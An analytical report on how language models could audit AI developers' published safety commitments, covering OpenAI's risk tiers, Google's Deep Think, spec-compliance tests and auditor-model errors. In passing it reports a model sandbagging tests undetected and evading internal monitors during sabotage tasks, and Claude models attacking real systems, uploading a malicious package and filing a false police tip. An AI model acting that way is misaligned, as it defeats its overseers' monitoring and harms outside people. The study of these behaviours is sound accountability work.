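Zhu first used the developers' own pages and announcements to establish which versions of each framework existed. Each saved file has a plain-text copy, a note of its source, and a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if the file changes. Version numbers alone would not have been enough, because developers had changed the text of nine files while keeping the same web address or version label.

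Developers' own summaries of their changes are a poor substitute for an archive. Zhu found that 30% of the material changes were missing from these summaries. The figure was 64% when it included changes that a developer mentioned without explaining what had happened. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and developers were more likely to leave these out than changes that strengthened one. Sometimes nobody can check the summary, because the earlier versions are gone. Anthropic lists the changes to its compliance framework, the document it wrote for SB 53, but has withdrawn the three earlier versions.

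A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone saved it, but not that it was the right file. *Tiered Model Risk Classification System*, for example, is a July 2026 record of OpenAI's framework from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors company policies. It is labelled "Hash verified" and quotes OpenAI as promising not to deploy any model that scores "critical" in any category. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains no such promise, and none of its three tiers is called critical. ConductAtlas withdrew its analysis in October, explaining that its latest published capture "was not the document".

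This mistake could have produced a false accusation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under the company's older Preparedness Framework. An auditor model that trusted the ConductAtlas quotation would have compared it with that rating and reported a clear breach. Someone has to open the archived file and confirm that it is the document the company published.

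### Extracting the obligations

A language model can do the first round of extraction. *DOCKET* (2026) used one on US federal rules, with instructions to list each obligation, permission, prohibition, condition and exception, who it applies to, and which larger rule it belongs to, so that exceptions stay attached to their rules. *Grounded Normative Rule Generation with Structured Search* (2026) adds fields for the trigger and the evidence, and instructs the model to leave a field blank if the text has nothing to fill it. Blank fields help an auditor spot promises that will be hard to check because they have no deadline or expected evidence.

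One pass through a document can miss many obligations. *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) extracted 569 obligations from a proposed US Environmental Protection Agency rule, then found another 278 in a second pass. The missed obligations were typically in passive sentences or definitions. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes separate stages for finding relevant sentences, splitting those that contain several rules, dealing with rules that nobody could judge, and resolving overlaps. Ordinary software then checks the rules against the source text.

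OpenAI's framework contains two obligations that matter here. They are in different sections, and the Fortune article runs them together.

| | Use risk tiers | Publish the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Action | Estimate a model's risks using tiers | Publish "details of these assessments" |
| Trigger | Planned deployment of a model the framework covers | Launch of a model the framework covers |
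| Deadline | Before deployment, by implication | At launch |
| Expected evidence | None named for the public | A system card or "other reporting" |
| Qualification | "where appropriate and practicable" | None, but "details" has no definition |

OpenAI commits to using tiers where it considers them appropriate and practicable, and to publishing details of its assessments, but it does not promise anywhere in the framework to publish the tiers themselves. A system card without tiers therefore does not by itself show that OpenAI broke its commitment. Nolan and Forlini's paraphrase makes the promise sound firmer than it is, and an auditor model that took the obligation from their article would repeat the error.

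OpenAI wrote much of the framework in the present tense ("We estimate"), so an auditor also has to decide whether such statements are promises. Zhu counts them as the strongest kind of commitment, reasoning that companies describe standing commitments this way in policy documents. Treating most of the framework as a description of current habits instead seems wrong, because OpenAI published it to meet a legal duty to have a framework and follow it. But the choice affects every later verdict, so a person should make it and write it down before giving the model any evidence.

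The audit also needs to treat the four risk categories separately. OpenAI defines three tiers for cyber offence and three for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also defines three for loss of control, but calls them exploratory except where they concern AI that improves itself. It defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, explaining that its approach is at an early stage and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Yet elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI writes that it reviews the tiers for "each" category before accepting a risk.

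*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) classifies Greek politicians' promises as fulfilled, deferred or contradicted. "Deferred" covers laws that leave the work to later government orders, which may never come. The commitment on harmful manipulation looks deferred in this sense, and an auditor could note that. Among the four verdicts, "undecidable from the wording" fits best, because careful readers could disagree about whether OpenAI had committed to using tiers that it had not yet written.

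### Deciding which releases count

A model can read announcements and list everything that might be a new release. Deciding which items trigger the obligation is harder. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 preview to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. The framework covers models that the company has "deployed externally", which probably includes the preview, although someone could argue that the real launch came in July.

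GPT-5.6 is also three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna. In August OpenAI put updated versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT with their own system card, but this is not one of the three releases in the allegation. Later in September it added two smaller GPT-6 models to Astra's card, along with "dots", agents that run on Astra. If we leave out dots and count the models in the June preview and the July release only once, OpenAI released eight models, which would mean 32 checks instead of 12.

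Some of the 32 may not belong in the audit. The framework applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on computing power, so the cheaper models could fall outside it. OpenAI also says that releasing an updated model may prompt a "lighter-touch" evaluation, which is separate from a full risk assessment, so the August versions of Sol and Luna might need less than a new model would. An auditor should record how it decides these cases, since a company could fairly object to a list that counts every minor update as a breach.

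Companies can also fail to announce an event that triggers a commitment. In February 2026 Google released an updated Deep Think mode and told the Midas Project that it ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing risk evaluations applied. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher thinks the updated mode had probably been running on the new model. A program that checked only for new model names would have missed the earlier date, but one that also checked for large jumps in test scores might have caught it, because Deep Think's score on a well-known reasoning test was more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro.

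### Finding the evidence

The auditing model should search for what the tiers describe as well as for the word "tier", because a company may report the same judgement in other words. In the framework, a model reaches tier three for cyber offence if, among other things, it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In Astra's card, OpenAI reports that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". The auditor should quote both passages. A reader could reasonably infer from them that Astra belongs in tier three, but this does not show that OpenAI's staff assigned it that tier.

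The other cards contain similar evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, as the preview's card did. Nolan and Forlini report that no section of the cards corresponds to any of the framework's four categories. That may be true of the headings, but the cards clearly cover some of the same risks.

Loss of control is the most contested category. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, and none of that framework's categories has that name. The Preparedness Framework's AI self-improvement category partly overlaps with it, though, because OpenAI's new framework lists self-improvement among the sources of loss of control. The GPT-5.6 models fell below the "High" threshold in that category.

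Astra's card also describes tests that bear on loss of control. In the framework, a tier-two model can reliably evade detection, including by people or software that monitor its chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering). OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. It could also sometimes get past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. A reader can't tell from these results which tier OpenAI would choose, because evading monitors "sometimes" may not count as evading them "reliably".

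The search for the missing tiers has to go beyond the system cards, because OpenAI allowed itself to publish its assessments in "other reporting", which could mean a blog post, a technical paper or a separate risk report. A person has to decide which places a reasonable reader would check, and the record should list them so that OpenAI or anyone else can point out any the auditor missed.

### Giving the verdicts

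The auditor model now judges one obligation at a time, using the agreed reading, and software compares its quotations with the archived text. The comparison has to allow for inexact quotations. In *TenetBench* (2026), a judge model gave 1,343 quotations as evidence that other models' answers had violated professional codes of ethics. Only 62% matched the answers exactly. Most of the rest differed in formatting or were shortened versions of real text, but 85 did not appear in the answers at all.

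Keeping the model version and its instructions fixed makes a verdict easier to reproduce. The judge in *TenetBench* repeated 298 of its 300 earlier verdicts when the researchers ran it again. That repeat run shows only that the judge is consistent, but a fixed setup lets OpenAI or a critic rerun the check and see whether a disagreement comes from the evidence, the instructions or the model.

Applied to the framework's actual wording, and taking Nolan and Forlini's word that the cards mention no tiers, the procedure gives these verdicts on whether OpenAI used its risk tiers:

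| Category | GPT-5.6 preview | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| CBRN weapons | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |
| Harmful manipulation | Undecidable from the wording | Undecidable from the wording | Undecidable from the wording |
| Loss of control | No public evidence | No public evidence | No public evidence |

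None of the 12 checks supports a verdict of "broken". Access to OpenAI's internal records could change the verdicts on the nine that lack public evidence. If staff had assigned the tiers privately, those verdicts would become "kept". If they had not, the verdict would often be "undecidable from the wording", because OpenAI could reply that using tiers had not been appropriate or practicable. An auditor would probably need a record of staff deciding that a tier was practicable and then failing to assign one to show a breach.

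The Midas Project has a better case on the other obligation, to publish details of the assessments. OpenAI appears to have met this obligation for cyber offence in all three releases, since the cards describe both test results and ratings. It is less clear whether OpenAI met it for loss of control. OpenAI writes in the framework that it currently estimates how severe and how probable these harms are, so a reader would expect to find something about those estimates at launch. Test results on evading monitors are relevant, but they are not estimates of probability or severity, and the wording is again too vague to settle whether they count as "details of these assessments".

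SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of the risk assessments, regardless of how OpenAI phrased its framework. An auditor should therefore check compliance with the statute separately. If OpenAI assessed loss of control under the framework but published no summary of the result, it could have breached the statute while keeping its own loosely worded promise. Nolan and Forlini describe the allegation mainly as a failure to publish a required assessment, and this version deserves more attention than the missing tier labels.

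### Reviewing the model's work

A person can review all 12 of these verdicts. A larger audit could divide the work as Zhu's study did. The model gave each of its 710 entries a confidence grade, a reason and quotations from both versions of the document. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them, including every material change with a low confidence grade and every entry affected by a later clarification of the rules.

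The review changed only 4 decisions about what had happened to a commitment, but 56 about whether the developer had announced the change. Most of these 56 went from "silent" to "partially announced", because the model had often treated a vague mention as no mention. In an audit, this kind of error would lead the model to report a false breach when a system card was loosely worded. A spot check of 45 of the remaining 466 entries led to one further change.

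These figures suggest that a reviewer's time is best spent on verdicts that depend on how much a general statement covers, such as the one on loss of control. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, because Zhu designed the rules and did the reviewing, and no one else coded the entries independently. If an audit might lead to an accusation, a second reviewer should judge at least the disputed checks without seeing the first reviewer's answer.

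### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance with SB 53 and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, while the newer framework explains how its practices align with specific legal requirements. OpenAI had described the relationship between the two in much the same way when it announced the newer framework on 28 May. The newer framework adds that the two documents together describe OpenAI's practices and that the Preparedness Framework sometimes goes further than the law.

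OpenAI seems to argue that a model assessed under the Preparedness Framework has had the assessment the newer document calls for. This is plausible for cyber offence and for biological and chemical weapons, where the two documents overlap heavily, but less convincing for loss of control, where they overlap only partly. OpenAI also names the newer document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law, so an auditor has to take the legally relevant obligations from the newer document.

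None of this answers the question that the nine checks leave open. It would be more useful to ask OpenAI, "Did your staff assign GPT-6 Astra a loss-of-control tier before its release, and where is that recorded?" OpenAI writes in the framework that it documents the results of its risk assessments in a model report, so someone at the company should be able to find the answer. If OpenAI quoted the relevant passage, the auditor could publish the quotation and note that outsiders had not seen the full report. The auditor should record a general statement of confidence next to the verdict, but such a statement is no reason to change the verdict.

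The dispute does not appear to have progressed since September. OpenAI has changed Astra's system card several times, but the changes it lists up to 29 September do not include risk tiers. No regulator appears to have announced a finding on the allegation by early December.

### Publishing and correcting

Each published verdict needs a date and a link to the exact version of the evidence. OpenAI revised Astra's card on 9, 22 and 29 September, so a verdict from 14 September might have been out of date by 22 September. Software can detect each revision and have the model repeat the affected checks. A person should then approve any new verdict, and the old one should stay visible, because journalists or officials may already have relied on it.

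ConductAtlas makes errors but corrects them well. On 5 September it recorded a change to OpenAI's framework that had not happened. Its software had read some of the surrounding web page, such as menus and titles, as part of the document. ConductAtlas' *Change record · Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) now replaces the original page. It gives the date of the withdrawal and a correction number, and explains that the error was the service's own and not a finding about OpenAI. An auditor who makes a false accusation should do at least as much and also tell the company.

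### What simpler methods would have found

A keyword search for "risk tier" would have been the quickest way to notice the problem, taking seconds per system card. If Nolan and Forlini are right, it would find no matches in any of the three. But someone who treated each empty result as a breach would report 12 broken promises and be wrong about the wording every time. The search would also miss the "Critical" rating and the tests of whether Astra can evade monitoring, since neither uses the framework's terms.

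A completeness score would probably have missed the problem, because a long system card like Astra's could still score highly despite the missing tiers. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) proposes rating safety documents from 0 to 4 in eight weighted categories, for a total of up to 100. The missing tiers would mainly affect the category for thresholds and decision rules, which is worth 12 points. Cutting that rating from 4 to 2 would lower a card's total by 6 points, and OpenAI's cards might not lose any, because they report thresholds from the Preparedness Framework.

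Samadi describes this as a measure of documentation, not safety, and gives little or no credit for work a company may have done but not reported. As with the White House scores, that rule is better suited to grading documentation than to an audit.

Checking each obligation separately takes longer and produces a less dramatic finding than the allegation. But it shows that the allegation is weak on the tiers, which OpenAI never promised to publish, and stronger on loss-of-control risk, for which the public has seen no estimate that OpenAI clearly identifies as such. It also leaves OpenAI with a specific question that it could answer with a single page from its records.

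## Can an audit reach what developers do, beyond what they publish?

Nobody outside OpenAI can look up which risk tiers its staff assigned. How much an outsider can check depends on what the commitment concerns.

| What the commitment concerns | Example | What an outsider can do without the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | OpenAI's promise to publish details of its risk assessments when it launches a model | Read the website and note the dates |
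| Model behaviour | xAI's rule against deploying a model that lies more than half the time on the MASK test | Run the test on the released model |
| Internal conduct | The White House promise to protect model weights, including from insiders | Read the company's own account, or wait for a leak or an incident |

Some commitments fit more than one row. A promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release is about what the company does internally, even if it later publishes the results. Commitments about unreleased models are the hardest to check, because outsiders may not know that a model exists.

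### Testing a model against its developer's spec

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a released model, much as privacy researchers can run an app and record its traffic. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models this way against three documents: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, and the rules behind Sparrow, a chatbot that Google's DeepMind described in 2022.

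The researchers used language models in three roles. A test maker wrote prompts for each statement in the document, a candidate answered them, and a judge decided whether the answers followed the statement. For example, OpenAI's spec includes a statement that models should be "rationally optimistic". The test maker proposed a scenario in which a student has failed an exam and wants encouragement, then wrote prompts to fit it. The judge rated the candidate's answers from 1 to 5, and the test maker used these ratings to choose the next scenarios. After three rounds, the researchers kept 20 prompts per statement.

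All the candidates then answered the same prompts. This time the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict and an explanation after reading the statement and examples of good and bad answers. On the exam prompt, GPT-4.1 failed because it made unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed because its encouragement was more balanced.

The study covered 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. For the main results, a developer's own model was both candidate and judge. Ahmed and colleagues see this as a minimum standard, since a model should at least satisfy its developer's document when another copy of that model judges it.

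| Developer | Document | Statements | Prompts | Answers that followed the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude's constitution, 2023 | 49 | 980 | 81.6% |
| OpenAI | Model Spec, April 2025 | 46 | 920 | 75.9% |
| Google | Sparrow rules, 2022 | 23 | 460 | 64% |

The scores changed little when the researchers averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies, so bias towards a developer's own model probably doesn't explain them. But the scores are a poor guide to which company best keeps its commitments, because each company was judged against a different document, and some documents are harder to follow than others. Google's low score may not even concern a current commitment, since Chan points out that it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google's models.

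The researchers' choice of prompts may also have lowered OpenAI's score. While writing the prompts for all three documents, they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to create the tests, answer them and judge the answers. In their main text, they describe keeping prompts from across the range of ratings, but their pseudocode favours prompts with low-rated answers. If they followed the pseudocode, the test consists largely of prompts on which GPT-4.1 scored badly, and the six-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to mean much.

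Developers have since replaced all these models, so the method is now more useful than the scores. Generating the answers cost about $60 and judging them about $25, so a small organisation could afford to repeat the test for every new release.

### From a score to a verdict

A score of 80% does not show whether a model kept any particular commitment. OpenAI's rule that models should never generate sexual content involving minors has no exceptions, so one clear violation would show that a model had broken it. Passing all 20 prompts would be weaker evidence that a model follows the rule, because a model that failed 14% of the time on prompts like these would still pass all 20 about 5% of the time.

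Some statements are easy to judge. OpenAI's spec asks for refusals of about one sentence, without preaching. When a prompt asked for help with a phishing message, all the judges agreed that GPT-4.1's one-line refusal complied and that longer ones from Claude and Gemini did not. (Google and Anthropic never promised to follow OpenAI's rule, so this was no breach on their part.)

The statement on imminent harm caused more trouble. OpenAI wanted its models to try to prevent harm in dangerous situations, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. One prompt described a friend lying unconscious by a pool, with an ambulance on its way, and asked for detailed CPR steps. Three models gave the steps, and every judge marked them as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues blame both the judges, for following the narrow wording over its spirit, and OpenAI, for the wording itself. An auditor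 would do better to record "undecidable from the wording", since the statement supports both giving the steps and withholding them. A verdict of "broken" would be misleading because giving the steps was an attempt to prevent harm, which the statement also requires.

People checked a small random sample of the *SpecEval* prompts, but the main results include no figure for how often the judges agreed with people. Other studies suggest that agreement varies widely. In *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025), three human experts divided up 1,200 responses and judged each against about 20 specifications. A model made the same 24,720 judgements, and its agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.86.

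Agreement was much lower in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), where three models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's spec. The kappa for the three raters was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the responses as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each flagged about 36%. Changing the judge could therefore move a developer's score by about 12 percentage points. The researchers traced most disagreements to different readings of the spec's principles, not to oversights, so a more careful judge wouldn't necessarily have helped.

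OpenAI now runs a similar test itself and has done more to check the grading. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the Model Spec, each with a short rubric explaining what compliance means for that prompt. To test the rubrics, people labelled invented responses as compliant or not, and the researchers investigated every case in which the automated grader disagreed with the labels. GPT-5 Thinking then graded real responses from 1 to 7, five times each, and only a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliance.

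GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The test also has fewer than three prompts per clause, too few to show much about any single promise. Part of GPT-4o's low score reflects rules that OpenAI added to the spec after training the model.

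Both tests use artificial prompts, and researchers at Anthropic caution that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Repeating the same questions over time can still reveal changes. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked refusals by OpenAI and DeepSeek models on more than 400 social issues and found that this method could detect unannounced changes in company policy.

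### Asking a model for its own rules

Most developers have not published a spec, so an auditor might ask the model what its rules are. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested how well models' descriptions of their rules match their behaviour, using a method called the Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit (SNCA).

For each of 45 kinds of harmful request, Mittal asked a model five questions, including when it would refuse, when it would help, and whether a fictional or professional setting would change its answer. A judge model sorted each set of answers into one of four types. Under an absolute rule the model always refuses, a conditional rule allows named exceptions, and an adaptive rule also depends on how the user frames the request. The judge labelled answers opaque if they were too vague to test. In separate conversations, the model then received requests from existing safety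 tests, and software compared its responses with the rule it had stated.

| Model | Absolute rules, out of 45 | Opaque rules, out of 45 | Consistency score (1 is perfect) | Harmful requests refused | Reworded harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.80 | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.55 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.29 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 | 0 | 0.25 | 56% | 19% |

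In the most common mismatch, a model said it would always refuse but then helped. Much of this depended on wording, since all four models refused far fewer of the reworded requests. The size of the gap is uncertain because software identified refusals by searching for 48 phrases and counted any substantive response without one as help, so it could have missed refusals that were worded differently. Mittal also describes the judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, as external to the models under test, although it was one of the four.

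Even a perfect version of this test would not show whether a developer kept a commitment. A model generates a description of its rules in the same way as any other text, and anyone at the company may not have written or approved it. Mittal treats the answers only as a proxy and does not claim to have found the model's real policy. The four models had the same type of rule for only 5 of the 45 kinds of request.

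DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, for example, ruled out all help with religious proselytising, but the model then gave such help. An auditor who took the answers as a commitment would accuse DeepSeek of breaking a rule it may never have made. An auditor could also miss a real breach if a model described exceptions that its developer's spec forbids. Such mismatches might still matter under a different commitment. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should be honest and transparent, and a model that misinforms users about its limits arguably falls short.

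### What developers could report about their specs

Outsiders can test only the situations they think of, while a developer can see how its model behaves in real use. Chan therefore proposes that developers publish results for every behaviour in their specs, or explain why they did not test it. In the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, OpenAI discussed how it stops the model from destroying data, but did not clearly test whether the model pauses for approval when it should.

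Chan also wants developers to report results from after release, and to publish a list of serious violations and how the company investigated each one. This would help an auditor tell an isolated failure from a pattern.

The other half of the proposal concerns what staff do. A developer could name the employee responsible for adherence, or describe how it prevents unauthorised changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. In July 2025 an unauthorised change of this kind led xAI's Grok to make antisemitic comments. Users could see the comments but not the security failure behind them, and xAI's August 2025 framework described no measures to prevent a repeat.

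Most of this evidence would still come from the company under audit. Chan acknowledges that outsiders could struggle to verify it, and that even an accurate figure may be hard to interpret, since nobody knows whether 98% adherence is meaningfully better than 95%. Chan also suggests hardware-signed attestation, which would reduce the need for trust. A chip produces a cryptographic proof of what is running on it, so outsiders could confirm that the system prompt in use matches the published one. Producing the proof might slow the model, and a developer may not accept that unless its competitors do too.

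### Which model was behind Deep Think?

A similar proof for the model itself would have helped in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* described the update as a "major upgrade" to a "specialized reasoning mode", which left open whether the underlying model had changed. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

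Google first answered the Midas Project by saying that the update still ran on Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, when Google was asked again, it added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch.

The first answer would have been a reasonable defence if Google had merely given the old model, Gemini 3 Pro, more time to think. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that anyone willing to spend enough on computing could already get such results from existing models. On this view, developers should test what a model can do with a large computing budget, and a good test of Gemini 3 Pro would also have covered Deep Think. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes Brown in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thought that Deep Think would need its own tests, even if it ran on the old model, if Google's set-up was much better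 than what outsiders could build.

In its announcement *Gemini 3.1 Pro* a week later, Google described the new model as "the upgraded core intelligence that makes those breakthroughs possible", referring to the Deep Think update. This supports the Midas Project's inference that Deep Think was already running on the new model. Mowshowitz reports that Google corrected its first statement but still held that its framework had not required new evaluations.

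The first statement may have been careless rather than dishonest. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the new model as "based on Gemini 3 Pro", and a spokesperson could have confused the two models. But an auditor who accepted the statement would have compared Deep Think with the wrong evaluations.

Google DeepMind eventually published results. The card reports a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, focused on Deep Think, covering five kinds of risk. The model stayed below the company's warning threshold in four. In cybersecurity, it passed that threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level. These results suggest that the week without published evaluations did little harm. They don't show whether Google finished the evaluation before it launched Deep Think, because the card gives only the month of publication, not the test dates.

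Google's framework ties new evaluations to gains in capability or performance, not to the release of a new model, so the jump in scores was probably enough to trigger them, although Google could dispute whether it was "material". If the auditor accepts that the jump triggered new evaluations, the right verdict on whether Google ran them in time is "no public evidence". Two internal records, a dated test report and a record of which model served Deep Think on launch day, would probably settle the question.

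### Incidents that Anthropic disclosed

Outsiders sometimes learn about a company's internal conduct because the company investigates itself and publishes the findings. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

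In October Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

An auditor could compare these incidents with Anthropic's statement that Claude should avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. Uploading a malicious package to a public software repository, as one model did, might count as drastic, though the word is open to interpretation. The auditor could not use the disclosures to compare Anthropic with other developers, because a company that investigates more thoroughly will find and report more incidents, and a company that reported none may not have looked for any.

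### What deeper access could establish

Auditors with access to a company could check many of these points themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit deserves, based on what the auditors could see and do.

| Level | Access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
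|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months with several versions of a system, plus written statements and a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months with some access to model internals, samples of test logs, decision records and staff in several departments | Sloppy practice, selective reporting of test results, basic security failures | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
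| 3, high | Years of full access to models, with authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, and large training runs that the company did not disclose | Very sophisticated deception, such as compromised monitoring or hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware and tamper-evident logs, with unannounced inspections by independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

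Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible in 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced.

Level 2 looks like the lowest level of audit that would help with the disputes over OpenAI and Google. Auditors at that level would read records of release decisions, where they could look for any risk tiers that OpenAI's staff assigned. They would also check that the model they tested is the one customers are using, which outsiders could not establish about Deep Think. At level 1, auditors mostly rely on the company's word for such facts. To check a promise about staffing, for instance, they would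 use an organisation chart and a few interviews.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the system it examined but wrong about the company. More access to that one system would not fix this. A developer may guard its public chatbot well but let staff use a more capable model with fewer restrictions, or store its model weights on poorly protected servers. A small change to a filter or tool can also make earlier findings obsolete. An auditor should therefore say which system and date each verdict covers, and avoid general statements that a company keeps its safety commitments.

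### Where a model reading internal logs could help

At level 2 and above, a large developer's test logs, release checklists, incident reports and meeting notes could run to far more pages than a team of human auditors can read, but an auditor model could work through all of them. It might also help protect confidentiality. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information too sensitive to hand over, so a model could run on the company's premises and release only its findings.

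If a developer promises to evaluate every materially improved model before release, ordinary software could compare the evaluation and release dates, but a language model would be more useful for searching the written records around the release. It could look for an engineer's objection that nobody answered, an approval that depended on a test nobody ran, or a warning that is missing from the published system card. Human auditors could then read those records and interview the people involved. The model could repeat the search every day, whereas staff interviews might happen once or twice a year.

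An audit would still cover only what someone had recorded and the company had supplied. Managers can make a decision in conversation and leave no note. A company could leave a training run out of the logs or provide only selected documents, and the remaining records might still look consistent. Brundage and colleagues propose several ways to find such omissions, including random samples of the logs, protection for whistleblowers, and accounts of how the company used its computing power. If the company's chips did far more work than its known models required, auditors would have reason to ask what else it had been training.

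Logs can also contain false information that everyone involved believed. The records of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests would presumably have described the targets as simulated, because the testers intended them to be. A model that relied on those descriptions could read about a break-in at a real company and report nothing unusual. To catch the error, it would need evidence outside the test records, such as network data showing that the traffic had left Anthropic's systems.

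## What mistakes do language model auditors make, and can they be caught?

An auditor model can make mistakes at every step, from the search for documents to the final verdict. Researchers measured many of these errors in 2025 and 2026, but mostly in law, finance and fact-checking, so their results are a better guide to the types of error to expect in an audit of safety commitments than to their frequency. Software can easily catch some errors. Others remain even when the audit is repeated or other models are asked for their verdicts, and can be found only by comparing the auditor's verdicts with human ones.

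### Working from the wrong documents

A search can miss a document because it is hard to find or because nobody kept a copy. *NitiBench+* (2026) tests models on Thai court cases, some decided under laws that have since changed. Models scored 0.79 points lower on the benchmark's scale when a repealed law was missing, and 0.25 points lower when they read an amended law in its current form. The strongest models gained the most from having the right text, because they build their answers on whatever text they receive. Better models are therefore unlikely to make up for a poor archive, such as one that lacks a safety framework the developer has withdrawn.

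A model can also rely on an outdated document even when it has the newer version that replaced it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* using internet standards, which newer standards often replace. Four models reviewed answers that cited a replaced standard, and saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old standard and the new one. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries from this record, so it wrongly listed 24 replaced standards as still in force.

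| Model | Errors caught from the two texts alone | Errors caught with the faulty record added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In most of the missed cases, the model approved the answer without reporting any problem. A warning that the record might be incomplete led the three larger models to catch most of the problems they had stopped catching, but it also brought back false alarms about standards that a newer one had only updated. An auditor who gives a model an incomplete list of framework versions could easily get worse verdicts than one who gives it no list.

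Putting dates on documents does not reliably stop language models from relying on outdated ones. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that a single outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. In a separate test, two large open models mostly ignored the dates when deciding whether old guidance still applied. Once told when the guidance had stopped applying, one model switched correctly in all 50 cases and the other in at least 47. Each archived framework should therefore list the dates it was published, took effect and stopped applying.

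### Overlooking an exception

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on requirements with nested exceptions, where a second exception can cancel the first and bring the requirement back. The model judged 61 of 68 cases correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. When the researchers repeated the seven failed cases ten times each, it was wrong all 70 times. A more detailed instruction reduced these failures from seven to four, but the model then wrongly approved 20 other cases.

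A month later, most of the original failures had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. An auditor therefore cannot rely on an error rate measured even a few weeks earlier.

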